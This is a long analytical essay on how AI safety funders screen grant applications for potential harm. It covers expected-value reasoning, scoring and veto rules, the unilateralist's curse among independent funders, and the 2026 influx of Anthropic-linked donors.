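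The ban looks most plausible for a project that raises the chance of extinction in return for some unrelated benefit, but a risk-neutral funder would usually refuse such a project too. A 1 in 20,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 400,000 expected deaths, even before counting future generations, and few grants could do enough good to outweigh that. For projects that both add to the danger and reduce it, funders can still use the paper's distinction between local and spreading harm to help decide which ones need the most investigation and who should bear the burden of proof.

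### Estimates that are too hopeful

A simpler reason to be wary of B is that the grantmaker's numbers may be wrong in a predictable direction. If 100 projects are each worth 10 units, and the grantmaker's estimates are as likely to be 5 units too high as 5 too low, the estimates are right on average. But if the grantmaker funds the ten projects with the highest estimates, all ten will almost certainly have been estimated at 15 and turn out to be worth 10. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the estimates get less reliable.

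The curse could affect estimates of the danger as well as of the projects. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* models how it might distort rankings of threats to humanity. There is little evidence about these threats, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If a funder has overestimated the danger from AI, both A and B are worth less than they seem, but that alone is no reason to prefer either.

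Overestimating the chance of success is different, because it does much more damage to the case for B.

| Average cut in the risk | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are correct | 0.005 points | 0.005 points |
| Success is half as likely as estimated | 0.0025 points | 0 |
| Success is half as likely and backfiring twice as likely | 0.0025 points | −0.005 points |

Halving the chance of success leaves A with half its expected value and B with none. If B is also twice as likely to backfire as the grantmaker thought, its expected value is negative. A risky project's expected value is its expected benefits minus its expected harms, so a modest mistake about either can make a project that looked good harmful on balance. If a speculative project can't do harm, such a mistake only makes it a worse use of money than it seemed.

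So even the LTFF manager who saw no case for risk aversion could hold B to a stricter threshold. For example, if a funder required the expected benefit to be at least three times the expected harm, B would fail, because its benefit is only twice its harm. The right margin depends on how wrong the funder's estimates tend to be, and possibly on whether other funders have already turned the project down. It should also shrink after a good investigation. The funder should correct for optimism only once, because if a grantmaker has already lowered the chance of success to allow for the curse, a further penalty will make the estimate too pessimistic.

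This argument's weak point is that it relies on knowing that A is harmless. If nobody has looked hard for ways A could backfire, its 0% risk of harm may be the most optimistic figure in either estimate.

### When the expected value won't settle

Some projects may have such heavy tails on both sides that estimating an expected value hardly makes sense. A project might, for example, have a 1 in 2 chance of doing 4 units of good, a 1 in 4 chance of doing 16 units of harm, and a 1 in 8 chance of doing 64 units of good. The series continues without end, with each outcome half as likely as the one before it, four times as large, and in the opposite direction.

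| Last outcome in the calculation | Expected value so far |
|---|---|
| 4 units of good | +2 |
| 16 units of harm | −2 |
| 64 units of good | +6 |
| 256 units of harm | −10 |
| 1,024 units of good | +22 |

The total swings by larger and larger amounts, so the project has no expected value. Collecting more results may not help either, because with some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, the average never settles on a value.

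No grant can do infinite good or infinite harm, so a real project has an expected value. But that value might depend almost entirely on outcomes too rare for anyone to estimate. Two sensible grantmakers could then disagree about whether the project is excellent or terrible because one of them considered a slightly more extreme possibility.

Taleb and colleagues think that greater uncertainty should make people more cautious. A wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of ruin, and good luck can't undo ruin. That is a good reason to refuse a grant if refusing is safe. But when there is already a 10% chance of catastrophe, the funder is also uncertain about what will happen if it refuses. Since an undefined expected value is not the same as a negative one, the funder needs a further reason to refuse, such as evidence that the bad tail is heavier than the good one.

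Without such evidence, the funder should be humble about its estimate, but it can still trust some comparisons. If the engineers can remove some of the harmful outcomes without losing any of the good ones, the project gets better no matter how heavy its tails are. Taleb and colleagues likewise recommend changing an action so that it can no longer lead to ruin. The engineers might test their method only on small models, or let outside experts examine it before any AI company sees it. These precautions could reduce the project's benefit, but they might make its worst case something the funder can estimate.

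## How funds screen applications for harm

A funder can investigate a dangerous project, fund it in stages or refuse it only if somebody notices the danger before the money goes out. Most AI safety funds rely on the same few people to notice danger and to look for hits.

### One application at the ARM Fund

Suppose the engineers send their proposal for training more reliable AI agents to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which tries to back long shots and screen out projects that could do serious harm.

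The fund assigns each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who writes an assessment of the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores the project from −5 to +5. The other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. If the average score is above a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3", the fund approves the grant. Other reviewers then check anything outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law, and almost every approved application passes this check.

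This process has no separate step for assessing harm. A lawyer would have no reason to object to the engineers' project, so the managers have to spot the danger themselves and account for it in the same score as the benefits they hope for. They also see the investigator's write-up before they score, so if the investigator treated the project as ordinary safety research and never asked what AI companies might do with the method, the others may not ask either.

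### What an average hides

Suppose three managers score the engineers' project. Two think it could be among the best grants of the year and give it +5. The third expects AI companies to copy the method and gives it −5. The average is (5 + 5 − 5) ÷ 3 = 1.67, so the fund rejects the project, although a fund that defers to a project's strongest supporters would have funded it.

The mathematician with the odd theory of artificial agents also gets an average of 1.67, because one manager loves the idea and gives it +5 while the other two expect nothing to come of it and give it 0. The average doesn't show that the managers disagree about whether the engineers' project is dangerous, but only about whether the mathematician's will work.

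Other ways of combining the same scores would give different results.

| Rule for funding | Mathematician (+5, 0, 0) | Engineers (+5, +5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 2.5 | Reject | Reject |
| At least one +5 | Fund | Fund |
| Most scores above 2.5 | Reject | Fund |
| At least one +5 and no −5 | Fund | Reject |

A funder that wants to bet on speculative projects but be careful with ones that could do harm should prefer the rule in the bottom row. The rule only works if managers reserve −5 for projects they think would do harm. If some managers also give −5 to projects they consider a terrible waste of money, the rule will block speculative projects too.

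The threshold also affects the screen. When two managers give +5, a project passes a threshold of 2.5 if the third gives it −2 or better, but a threshold of 3 requires at least a 0. A fund that lowers its threshold to spend a large donation will therefore approve more projects that one manager thinks are harmful, even though the projects are no less dangerous than before.

### Can −5 stand for a catastrophe?

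The worst AI safety grants might do hundreds of times as much harm as a typical grant does good. If each point on the scale stands for 10 units of good or harm, a manager who expects a project to do 5,000 units of harm should score it −500, but the lowest available score is −5.

This makes no difference when three managers score a project, because a single −5 is enough to block it. It starts to matter when more managers give scores.

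| Scores | Average score | Average of what the managers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Two at +5, one at −5 | 1.67 | −1,633 units |
| Three at +5, one at −5 | 2.5 | −1,213 units |
| Four at +5, one at −5 | 3 | −960 units |
| Nine at +5, one at −5 | 4 | −455 units |

With five managers, the project passes a threshold of 2.5 even though, on average, they expect it to be disastrous. Asking more people makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger, but gives that person's score less weight. If each manager independently has a 30% chance of noticing, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will. But if only one does and the other four are enthusiastic, the fund may still pay for the project.

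One good reason to keep the limit is that if managers averaged their raw estimates, whoever imagined the biggest disaster would decide every grant, and that person might be wrong. Managers could also use the scores to express how strongly they want a grant to go ahead rather than how much good it would do, in which case −5 is low enough for any harm. Either way, a fund would do better to discuss a −5 before averaging it, because the objector may know something that would change the other scores.

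### When one or two people decide

The LTFF used the same scale, but by 2023 it often had few scores to average. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who was stepping down as the fund's chair, explained that one manager assessed most applications and she gave them a second look. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, so its acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%.

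Most managers worked on the fund three to ten hours a week. Six managers working five hours each would have had less than two hours per application. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine", though she had no particular reason to think its grants had got worse.

A champion has much more influence over the average when only two people score. A champion's +5 takes a project past a threshold of 2.5 as long as the other person gives it +1. Oliver Habryka, another manager, had described a similar practice in 2022. The LTFF generally funded a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and a manager needed a very good reason to veto a colleague's favourite. This is a sensible way to find hits, and it would probably get the mathematician funded, but a manager who felt only uneasy about the engineers' project would be expected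 to let it through.

The result of screening depends heavily on who reads the application. Caleb Parikh, then the only full-time employee of EA Funds, thought quite a few grants looked marginal to some managers but "pretty negative" to others, especially the more experienced ones. If two of a fund's six managers would recognise a particular danger, and the fund picks two of the six at random to read the application, there is a 40% chance that neither reader will recognise it.

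Someone replying to Bergal suggested rating harm separately. Junior grantmakers with extra training in downside risk would assess each application, and a senior colleague would check only those they wanted to fund but had rated as dangerous, so that the most experienced people worked where they were most useful. But Bergal had found that weaker evaluators sometimes missed a consideration that made a grant look pretty bad to her. She often couldn't tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Under the proposed system, no senior grantmaker would see a dangerous project that a junior one had rated as safe. A fund could reduce this problem by having senior staff also read a random sample of projects rated low-risk.

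### The dispute over policy applications

The LTFF was more cautious about projects that would deal directly with policymakers. In August 2022 weeatquince, a critic with experience of policy work in Britain, argued in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund was rejecting almost all such projects. The critic knew of five groups that had seemed competent but were rejected, one of which later got money from another funder.

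The explanations that applicants received also worried weeatquince. Some applicants reported hearing that the managers saw serious downside risks but couldn't specify them. Others heard that the fund had wanted to support them but an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. Another reported worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the managers came to dislike it.

Bergal defended the higher bar. She pointed out that the fund regularly paid for policy research and had made three grants in the previous year for work involving policymakers, two of them to new projects. She was warier of new organisations than of other projects because new organisations tend to survive even if a funder later decides they aren't worth supporting. As for the anonymous objections, people sometimes gave the managers information about an applicant that made a project look riskier, and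 the managers kept it confidential to protect their sources.

She also relied heavily on advice from people already working in policy, who knew more than she did. She thought they had a legitimate stake in the decision because a badly run project could damage their own work.

Ian David Moss, who knew how several funders in effective altruism made decisions, replied that they tended to overrate the risk of accidental harm, especially from new policy projects. In his experience, they relied on a general impression and rarely worked out how a project could do harm, how likely that was, and how it compared with the possible benefits. They also almost never considered the risk of doing nothing, for example by asking who would get a policymaker's attention if the applicant didn't.

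Bergal answered that the fund didn't have time to do a numerical risk analysis for every application. She said none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed to have a huge upside. She didn't think longtermists had very good concrete proposals for AI policy, so she saw a modest benefit and some danger from the particular person or project. Moss accepted that numerical analysis of every application was too much to ask of EA Funds, but he didn't think an extreme version of the precautionary principle was a good substitute.

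Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, broadly agreed with Bergal. But weeatquince later pointed out that none of the five rejected groups had focused on AI, so Bergal's doubts about AI policy may not have applied to them.

The evidence doesn't show whether the LTFF was too cautious. Five rejections are weak evidence unless we know how good the projects were, and weeatquince acknowledged that all of them might have been net-negative in expectation. Outsiders couldn't check the confidential reports or see all the successful applications. Habryka said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants.

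Bergal's argument about the small upside is the stronger part of her defence. A project with a modest benefit and some danger can fail an ordinary expected-value test, without any special rule for harm. The unexplained rejections are harder to justify. An applicant who knows that the managers fear a clumsy meeting with officials can hire someone good at communications, as weeatquince suggested, but nobody can fix or dispute a risk that the fund won't describe. Managers can usually name the kind of harm they fear without revealing who raised it, though this is difficult when they worry about the applicant's character.

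### Too many vetoes

Critics also thought the fund lacked people who understood policy. Its website at the time listed four managers, all with degrees in computer science. The fund had just added Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns, but she had left by the time Bergal stepped down. Without managers who understand policy, a fund has to ask outside experts, and weatequince worried about a fund asking several and letting any one of them veto a grant.

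If the experts object to different things, almost every project will have at least one opponent. Bergal had noticed that people in policy disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good. Habryka replied that managers rarely consulted more than one or two experts about an application. But he agreed that in policy and biological risk, a negative opinion from an expert usually meant no grant. He also thought the fund might be consulting more experts about policy than about other subjects.

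Austin Chen's two imaginary portfolios can illustrate how quickly vetoes add up. In the mild portfolio, the hits are worth 1,000 units and the harm comes to 400. In the severe one, the hits are worth 2,000 and the harm comes to 3,000. Suppose each expert independently objects to 20% of the hits and 60% of the harmful projects, and a single objection blocks a project.

| Experts with a veto | Hits lost | Harmful projects stopped | Net gain, mild portfolio | Net gain, severe portfolio |
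|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | +40 | +1,400 |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | −24 | +1,800 |
| 3 | 49% | 94% | −114 | +1,832 |
| 5 | 67% | 99% | −276 | +1,625 |

In the mild portfolio, one expert improves the results slightly, but two are worse than no screen. In the severe portfolio, a third expert is still worth adding, but beyond three the lost hits outweigh the extra protection. If the experts are pickier and each objects to half of the hits, five of them will let through only 3%. Adding experts blocks more hits only because they disagree, since five experts who always objected to the same projects would block no more than one.

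A fund can do better by asking three experts and rejecting a project only if at least two object. With the original numbers, it would lose about 10% of the hits and stop about 65% of the harmful projects. That beats a single expert on both counts, for a gain of 155 units in the mild portfolio and 1,736 in the severe one. The rule may not do better when one expert knows something the other two don't, such as a biologist who realises that an experiment would reveal how to make a virus more dangerous. For this reason, the fund should hear the experts' reasons before counting their objections.

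### Funding without a vote against

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies much less on averages. In its 2025 round, the evaluators estimated how much good additional money to each applicant would do, then revised their estimates after discussing them. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, decided how far to defer to each evaluator. SFF also created an imaginary evaluator with the average of everyone's views, but it accounted for only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the recommended total.

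This helps projects that only a few people like. One of the three panels of evaluators recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. The other two panels and the average evaluator recommended nothing.

The drawback is that SFF adds up the sums that evaluators recommend, and nobody can recommend a negative sum. An evaluator who thinks the engineers' project is dangerous can only recommend $0, the same as one who thinks it is useless. The engineers would still get the money the enthusiasts recommended unless the worried evaluator changed the enthusiasts' minds in discussion or persuaded Tallinn, who can adjust the final amounts.

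Some money also goes out before the full panel has considered a project. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that applicants must first win a "speculation grant" to be guaranteed a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Speculation grants work well for finding a project's champions, but they can come too early for a check on harm. In 2025 SFF had already awarded the Secure AI Project $520,000 when its evaluators recommended $383,000. There is no sign that they thought the project harmful, but if they had, it would have been too late to stop the first payment.

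Lightcone Commons, the joint funding round that took much of the LTFF's remaining money, uses SFF's method for many funders at once. Under the rules that its founder, Habryka (2026), set out in *Lightcone Commons*, each funder controls its own money, and neither funders nor evaluators can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Staff give every application one to five stars, so a harmful project and a useless one can both get the lowest rating. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders give on their advice. They earn no fee for talking others out of a harmful grant, though doing so might lead funders to trust them with more money later.

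Funders on the platform can also give individual grantors a budget to spend immediately. If a later funding round supports the same project, the grantor gets the money back. Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well. This is a form of retroactive funding, and it shares the usual weakness that a grantor who backs a harmful project loses no more of their budget than one who backs a useless project, unless the funder steps in. Funders can review each of these grants themselves, have staff use a simple checklist, or let the grantor act alone. Letting the grantor act alone is fine for the mathematician, but a funder should want to see the engineers' proposal before the grantor funds it.

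Manifund also gives budgets to individuals, whom it calls regrantors. Bergal said that LTFF managers had to assess whatever applications came in, while regrantors could pick the projects that excited them most. One person who had talked to Manifund's staff heard that people readily volunteered for the role but were slower to give the money away. Their hesitation may have stopped some bad grants, but it is a poor screen for harm because someone who is just busy or indecisive will delay good projects too.

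The LTFF's successor may be at least as open to long shots. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises funding that is fast and "tolerant of failure", but it doesn't describe any screen for harm. Most grants will be under $150,000, which limits the fund's financial losses on a project but not the harm the project can do. The fund has a full-time head and plans to explain representative grants in quarterly reports, which should at least let outsiders see how it makes decisions.

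A fund may also inherit a screen designed to avoid legal and reputational risk rather than harm. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh explained that the legal and reputational risks of unusual grants had gradually led him to narrow what he would consider. Such a screen can lead a fund to reject some of its best long shots, yet the engineers' project would probably pass it easily. EA Funds is trying to make unusual grants easier for the new team.

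### Sign-off at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving relies on approval by senior staff. On some teams, a grantmaker has to write up the case for a grant and get senior colleagues to sign off before taking it further. Teams often skip this stage when they renew a grant without making it much larger. Renewals can look safer than they are, because a grantee's work may have changed a lot since the first grant. Some senior staff have a small budget for "discretionary" grants, which don't need the standard approval.

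The senior colleague can refuse, but knows the project mostly through the grantmaker who champions it. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on the funder's AI governance team, says a big part of the job is arguing for good proposals to people who don't have time to investigate them (Hazell 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). The funder has long known about this gap. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that decision-makers usually know much less about a project than the grantmaker does, and that the grantmaker knows much less than the applicant. It responded by hiring experts and relying heavily on their judgement.

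That makes sense for finding hits, but it makes it harder for the funder to back only projects whose worst case is acceptable. A senior colleague can judge only the worst case described in the write-up, unless they think of another. The funder's internal guidance does ask for objections as well as arguments in favour. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) includes a section on noting and considering reservations. It would be safer still to have someone other than the champion write the case against any project that might do serious harm.

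Finding that person may be difficult. Hazell roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million each. He regularly saw proposals that might have met the standard for funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. Investigating every grant a second time would lengthen those delays, so it makes sense to reserve second investigations for projects like the engineers'.

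Hazell also stresses that grantmakers can do more than accept or reject a proposal. They can change its budget, shorten the grant, or hold back the second half of the money until the project reaches certain milestones. A funder could therefore pay for the engineers' private trial first and decide about publication later.

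## What happens when several funders decide separately

When one fund rejects the engineers, they can take the same proposal to another, so screening can be much less reliable across several funds than within each one. Suppose five funders consider a harmful project independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one funds it is 41%.

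### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each act alone, a harmful act becomes more likely, because whether it happens depends on the person who most overrates it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person to introduce the rabbits, which went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

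In their model, a project has a true value V, which can be negative. Each of N people estimates that value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the probability that at least one person goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. A person deciding alone has a 16% chance of going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

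In this model, no funder is selfish or biased towards action, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as more funders join, even though the average gets more accurate.

Grants differ from the rabbit example in that several funders can each pay for part of a project. If a clumsy advocacy campaign does more damage the more money it has, one mistaken funder causes only part of the possible harm. But $200,000 from a single funder is enough for the engineers to build their training method, and AI companies can then copy it no matter how many funders paid.

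### More funders also find more hits

The same arithmetic helps the mathematician. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of turning down a project that is good but odd. The chance that all five turn it down is 0.6^5, or only 8%. (The 60% assumes that funders tend to underrate odd projects. If their errors were as likely to be too high as too low, each would approve a clearly good project more than half the time.)

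| Independent funders | Harmful project gets funded | Good but odd project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% |

Additional funders mostly add hits at first, then mostly harm. Increasing the number of funders from five to twenty gets another 8% of the good projects funded, but also another 47% of the harmful ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common and have equally large effects, the best number of funders is four. For Chen's imaginary portfolios, it is six for the mild one and three for the severe one.

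### When funders make the same mistakes

Funders' judgments are rarely independent. AI safety grantmakers read the same research, consult many of the same experts and often know each other. Suppose that all five funders decide as a single funder would on some share of projects and judge the rest independently.

| How often the five share one verdict | Harmful project gets funded | Good but odd project goes unfunded |
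|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 8% |
| Half the time | 25% | 34% |
| Always | 10% | 60% |

Shared errors therefore weaken the curse but also remove most of the benefit of having several funders. In 2023, Linch warned that independent funders can fall into the curse, but that well-coordinated ones are more likely to make the same errors as each other.

The lower figure for harm is less reassuring than it looks, because when the funders are wrong together, all five may pay for the same harmful project, which then has more money and can do more harm. An average of 0.5 funders pay for each harmful project, whether or not the errors are correlated. A shared mistake can also cover a whole class of projects. If all five funders wrongly believe that a certain type of AI benchmark is safe, they will fund every promising application to build one.

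Agreement among funders can also look like stronger evidence than it is. In the discussion of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay arguing against the principle of conformity, one reader imagined a population in which 90% of people get their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru looks like a lone maverick, even if the other 10% all reached the opposite view separately. Similarly, if five funders refuse a policy project on the same expert's advice, their refusals reflect only that expert's opinion.

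### Projects that other funders have declined

A donor who hears about a project late has a further problem. Better-informed funders may already have looked at it and declined, so projects still seeking money tend to be worse than they look. This is *adverse selection*. Linch gave new donors some disguised examples, mostly from the LTFF:

- An academic proposed a supposedly new line of research on existential safety. A scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was a common line of inquiry there.
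- One application had a lot of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but Linch and colleagues couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.
- Another funder had already rejected an applicant who wanted to work in a sensitive field. When Linch asked why, that funder described serious problems with the person's professional competence.
- A manager had heard rumours about an applicant with a promising proposal. Linch investigated and found problems of integrity or character serious enough to rule out a grant.

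Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects on Linch's list. Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects and would probably have rejected others.

Linch chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, so they don't show how often rejected projects are dangerous. The LTFF mostly rejected projects because the expected benefit didn't justify the cost. Linch also included the application whose warning signs turned out to be false alarms, as an example of caution whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

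How much a refusal should worry a donor depends on who has evaluated the project. Suppose 80% of the projects that appeal to a donor are good but odd and 20% are harmful, and that other funders make mistakes at the rates given above.

| What the donor learns | Chance that the project is harmful |
|---|---|
| No other funder has seen it | 20% |
| One funder refused it | 27% |
| Five funders refused it independently | 65% |
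| One funder refused it and four copied the refusal | 27% |

A new donor often can't tell which row applies. Other funders may never have seen the project, or one may have rejected it for a bad reason or for a reason the donor doesn't care about.

Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), treats this mostly as a case of the *winner's curse*. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and therefore overpays. Similarly, if other people could have funded a project, a grantmaker's money makes a difference only when all of them have declined, perhaps because they knew something the grantmaker doesn't. He recommends asking them why they declined, though some of their reasons may be secret or take too long to explain.

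Stein-Perlman's rule for small grants makes an exception for projects that could do harm. Under this rule, a donor could still fund the mathematician quickly but should call other funders before paying the engineers. He cautions that many of his points come from reasoning, not experience.

### Should each funder be more cautious?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. People can do this by sharing their information, lowering their own estimates of the action's value or letting the group decide.

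Lowering estimates takes the least effort, because funders can do it without talking to each other. Sensible bidders in an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, and a funder can similarly ask what a project would be worth if everyone else had refused it. In one version of the model, each person should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people are deciding, or above 1 when four are.

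If all four funders raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one of them funds a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance that none of them funds a project worth 0.75 rises from under 1% to 13%. Most of the reduction in risk depends on all four acting together. If only one funder raises its threshold, the harmful project still has a 42% chance of being funded.

Letting the group decide is more reliable but misses more hits. Here are some rules five funders could use, assuming they judge independently. For the veto, suppose each funder would block half of the harmful projects and a tenth of the good ones.

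| Rule | Harmful project gets funded | Good but odd project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can pay | 41% | 92% |
| Any funder can pay unless another vetoes | 2% | 56% |
| Two funders must approve | 8% | 66% |
| A majority must approve | 1% | 32% |
| One central funder decides | 10% | 40% |

Majority voting does very well in Bostrom and colleagues' model because the typical person in it is right. But it does badly with hits that most funders underrate, which are the ones a hits-based funder most wants to find.

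A shared veto gives strong protection, but it reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic funder now decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can block a resolution. Vetoes inside a single fund have the same drawback, but the fund can enforce them. Independent donors would have to give up some control over their own money, and any who disagreed with a veto could leave.

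A central funder saves the most duplicated work. It also leaves rejected applicants with nowhere else to apply, and Linch noted that people may be afraid to criticise a funder when there are only one or two. Requiring a second funder's approval does better than a single central funder on both measures in the table, and seems a good rule for risky projects. For speculative projects, it would only lose hits. All of these rules depend on funders thinking differently. If the five always reach the same verdict, every row of the table becomes 10% and 40%.

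### The cost of asking around

Funders can share information and still make their own decisions. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for questions about applicants, Linch replied that one was in preparation. Parikh added that the LTFF and a team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications.

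The main drawback of consulting other funders is delay. Chen pointed out that a funder who consults several has to wait for the slowest to reply, who may be ill or on holiday. Funds that work in rounds can send out one list of 40 names, whereas a fund that makes decisions all year has to interrupt people for each one.

His suggestion to check only grants above about $50,000 would avoid much of this, but small grants can be dangerous too. A safer rule would be to skip the check only when a grant is small and nobody can think of a way it could do serious damage.

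Checks also raise problems of privacy and fairness. A reader called Yellow objected that it is odd for funders to share information with each other if it is too private or unkind to publish. Yellow thought funders should expose faked data publicly and drop vaguer concerns, or at least let other funders judge for themselves. The objection is serious because applicants can't correct a rumour they never hear, and a few funders who talk to each other could shut someone out of the field.

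Linch would keep some things private even from other funders, including:

- the fact that a proposal had fallen short of the LTFF's bar
- a poor opinion of work that the other funder can read and is able to judge
- anything that an applicant disclosed in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had stopped a project

Linch would report an expert's view that supposedly novel work was standard, since a busy funder outside the field might not realize this. Linch would also share conclusions about someone's character, but would share the information behind them only if its source agreed.

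Sharing evidence instead of verdicts also helps keep funders independent. A funder that learns why the first funder rejected a project can judge whether the reason is good, but one that hears only about the rejection may copy it. If four funders copy the first, the chance that a good but odd project goes unfunded rises from 8% to 60%.

### The case against conformity

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Many other mavericks did things that their contemporaries hated and later generations admired.

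One reply is that this record may suffer from the same survivorship bias as Karnofsky's list of successful donors. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse could be real even if mavericks have done more good than harm, because other pressures used to hold too many of them back. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* counters that those pressures persist, since people still defer to their friends and lose funding when they dissent, and that a general rule of conformity would make this worse. According to the essay, anyone who opposes a project should argue about the specific harm it might do.

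That is good advice for funders, and the conformity objection is strong for speculative projects. A fifth funder who backs the mathematician's theory when four others think it worthless risks only money, but one who backs a project the others think is dangerous also risks other people's safety.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, asks when people need to worry about the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. The engineers' method would go straight from a published paper to AI companies, with no equivalent of a drug trial to test whether it speeds up AI too much. A funder therefore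 has less reason to count on someone else to stop it later.

### The new donors of 2026

The number of possible funders grew sharply in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three large pools of stock that the company, its employees and its founders intend to give to charity.

| Source | Approximate value | When it can be given |
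|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112 billion | Within about a year, if they go ahead |

The first two figures use the share price on 23 November and the third uses the price at the initial sale. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding.

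Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem to address. But even a small share of it would be a lot for a field in which Coefficient Giving expected to commit about $1 billion in 2026.

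Anthropic's employees are the funders most likely to run into the unilateralist's curse. The company has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and about half take part in its donation programme. If a team with a harmful project approaches 20 of them, and each has a 10% chance of saying yes, there is an 88% chance that at least one funds it. The team can improve its odds by first approaching the people who seem easiest to persuade.

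It is still unclear whether these donors will coordinate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said he had basically no idea how much money would come through his organisation, because Anthropic's donors are just individuals. But he said Coefficient Giving does compare notes with another large institution, the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

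Many employees may end up coordinating because they use the same funds. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* (2026) reports that most of the employees its author had spoken to would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate charities themselves. Some work 60 to 80 hours a week and find direct requests for money stressful. The author acknowledges a conflict of interest from working for an organisation that recommends funds to these donors.

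Abraham Rowe replied that this would limit the damage but also the number of hits. He thought the existing funds had similar views, that the AI funds coordinated heavily, and that sending most donations through them would concentrate power in a few dozen people. He wanted more funds with independent ideas, and more individuals with budgets to give away.

Donors who choose for themselves may still think alike. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* predicts that Anthropic's employees will make similar choices because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It accepts that some employees may fund Anthropic's critics, and treats the prediction as something to test. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, judged in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) that groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to get much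 of the money.

A shared financial interest is worse than the random errors in the model because it biases everyone's estimate in the same direction. Employees who would profit from more capable AI agents may all underestimate the risk of the engineers' method. If that raised each donor's chance of wrongly approving it from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one of five independent donors funded it would rise from 41% to 83%.

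New donors also have little to learn from, because funders keep most of their reasoning in internal documents. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three people discussing the coming money complained about this secrecy, which they attributed partly to funders' worries about how journalists would use the documents. They proposed a fellowship in which newcomers could read those documents and work alongside experienced grantmakers. This would spread knowledge of past mistakes, but it might also pass on the established funders' blind spots.

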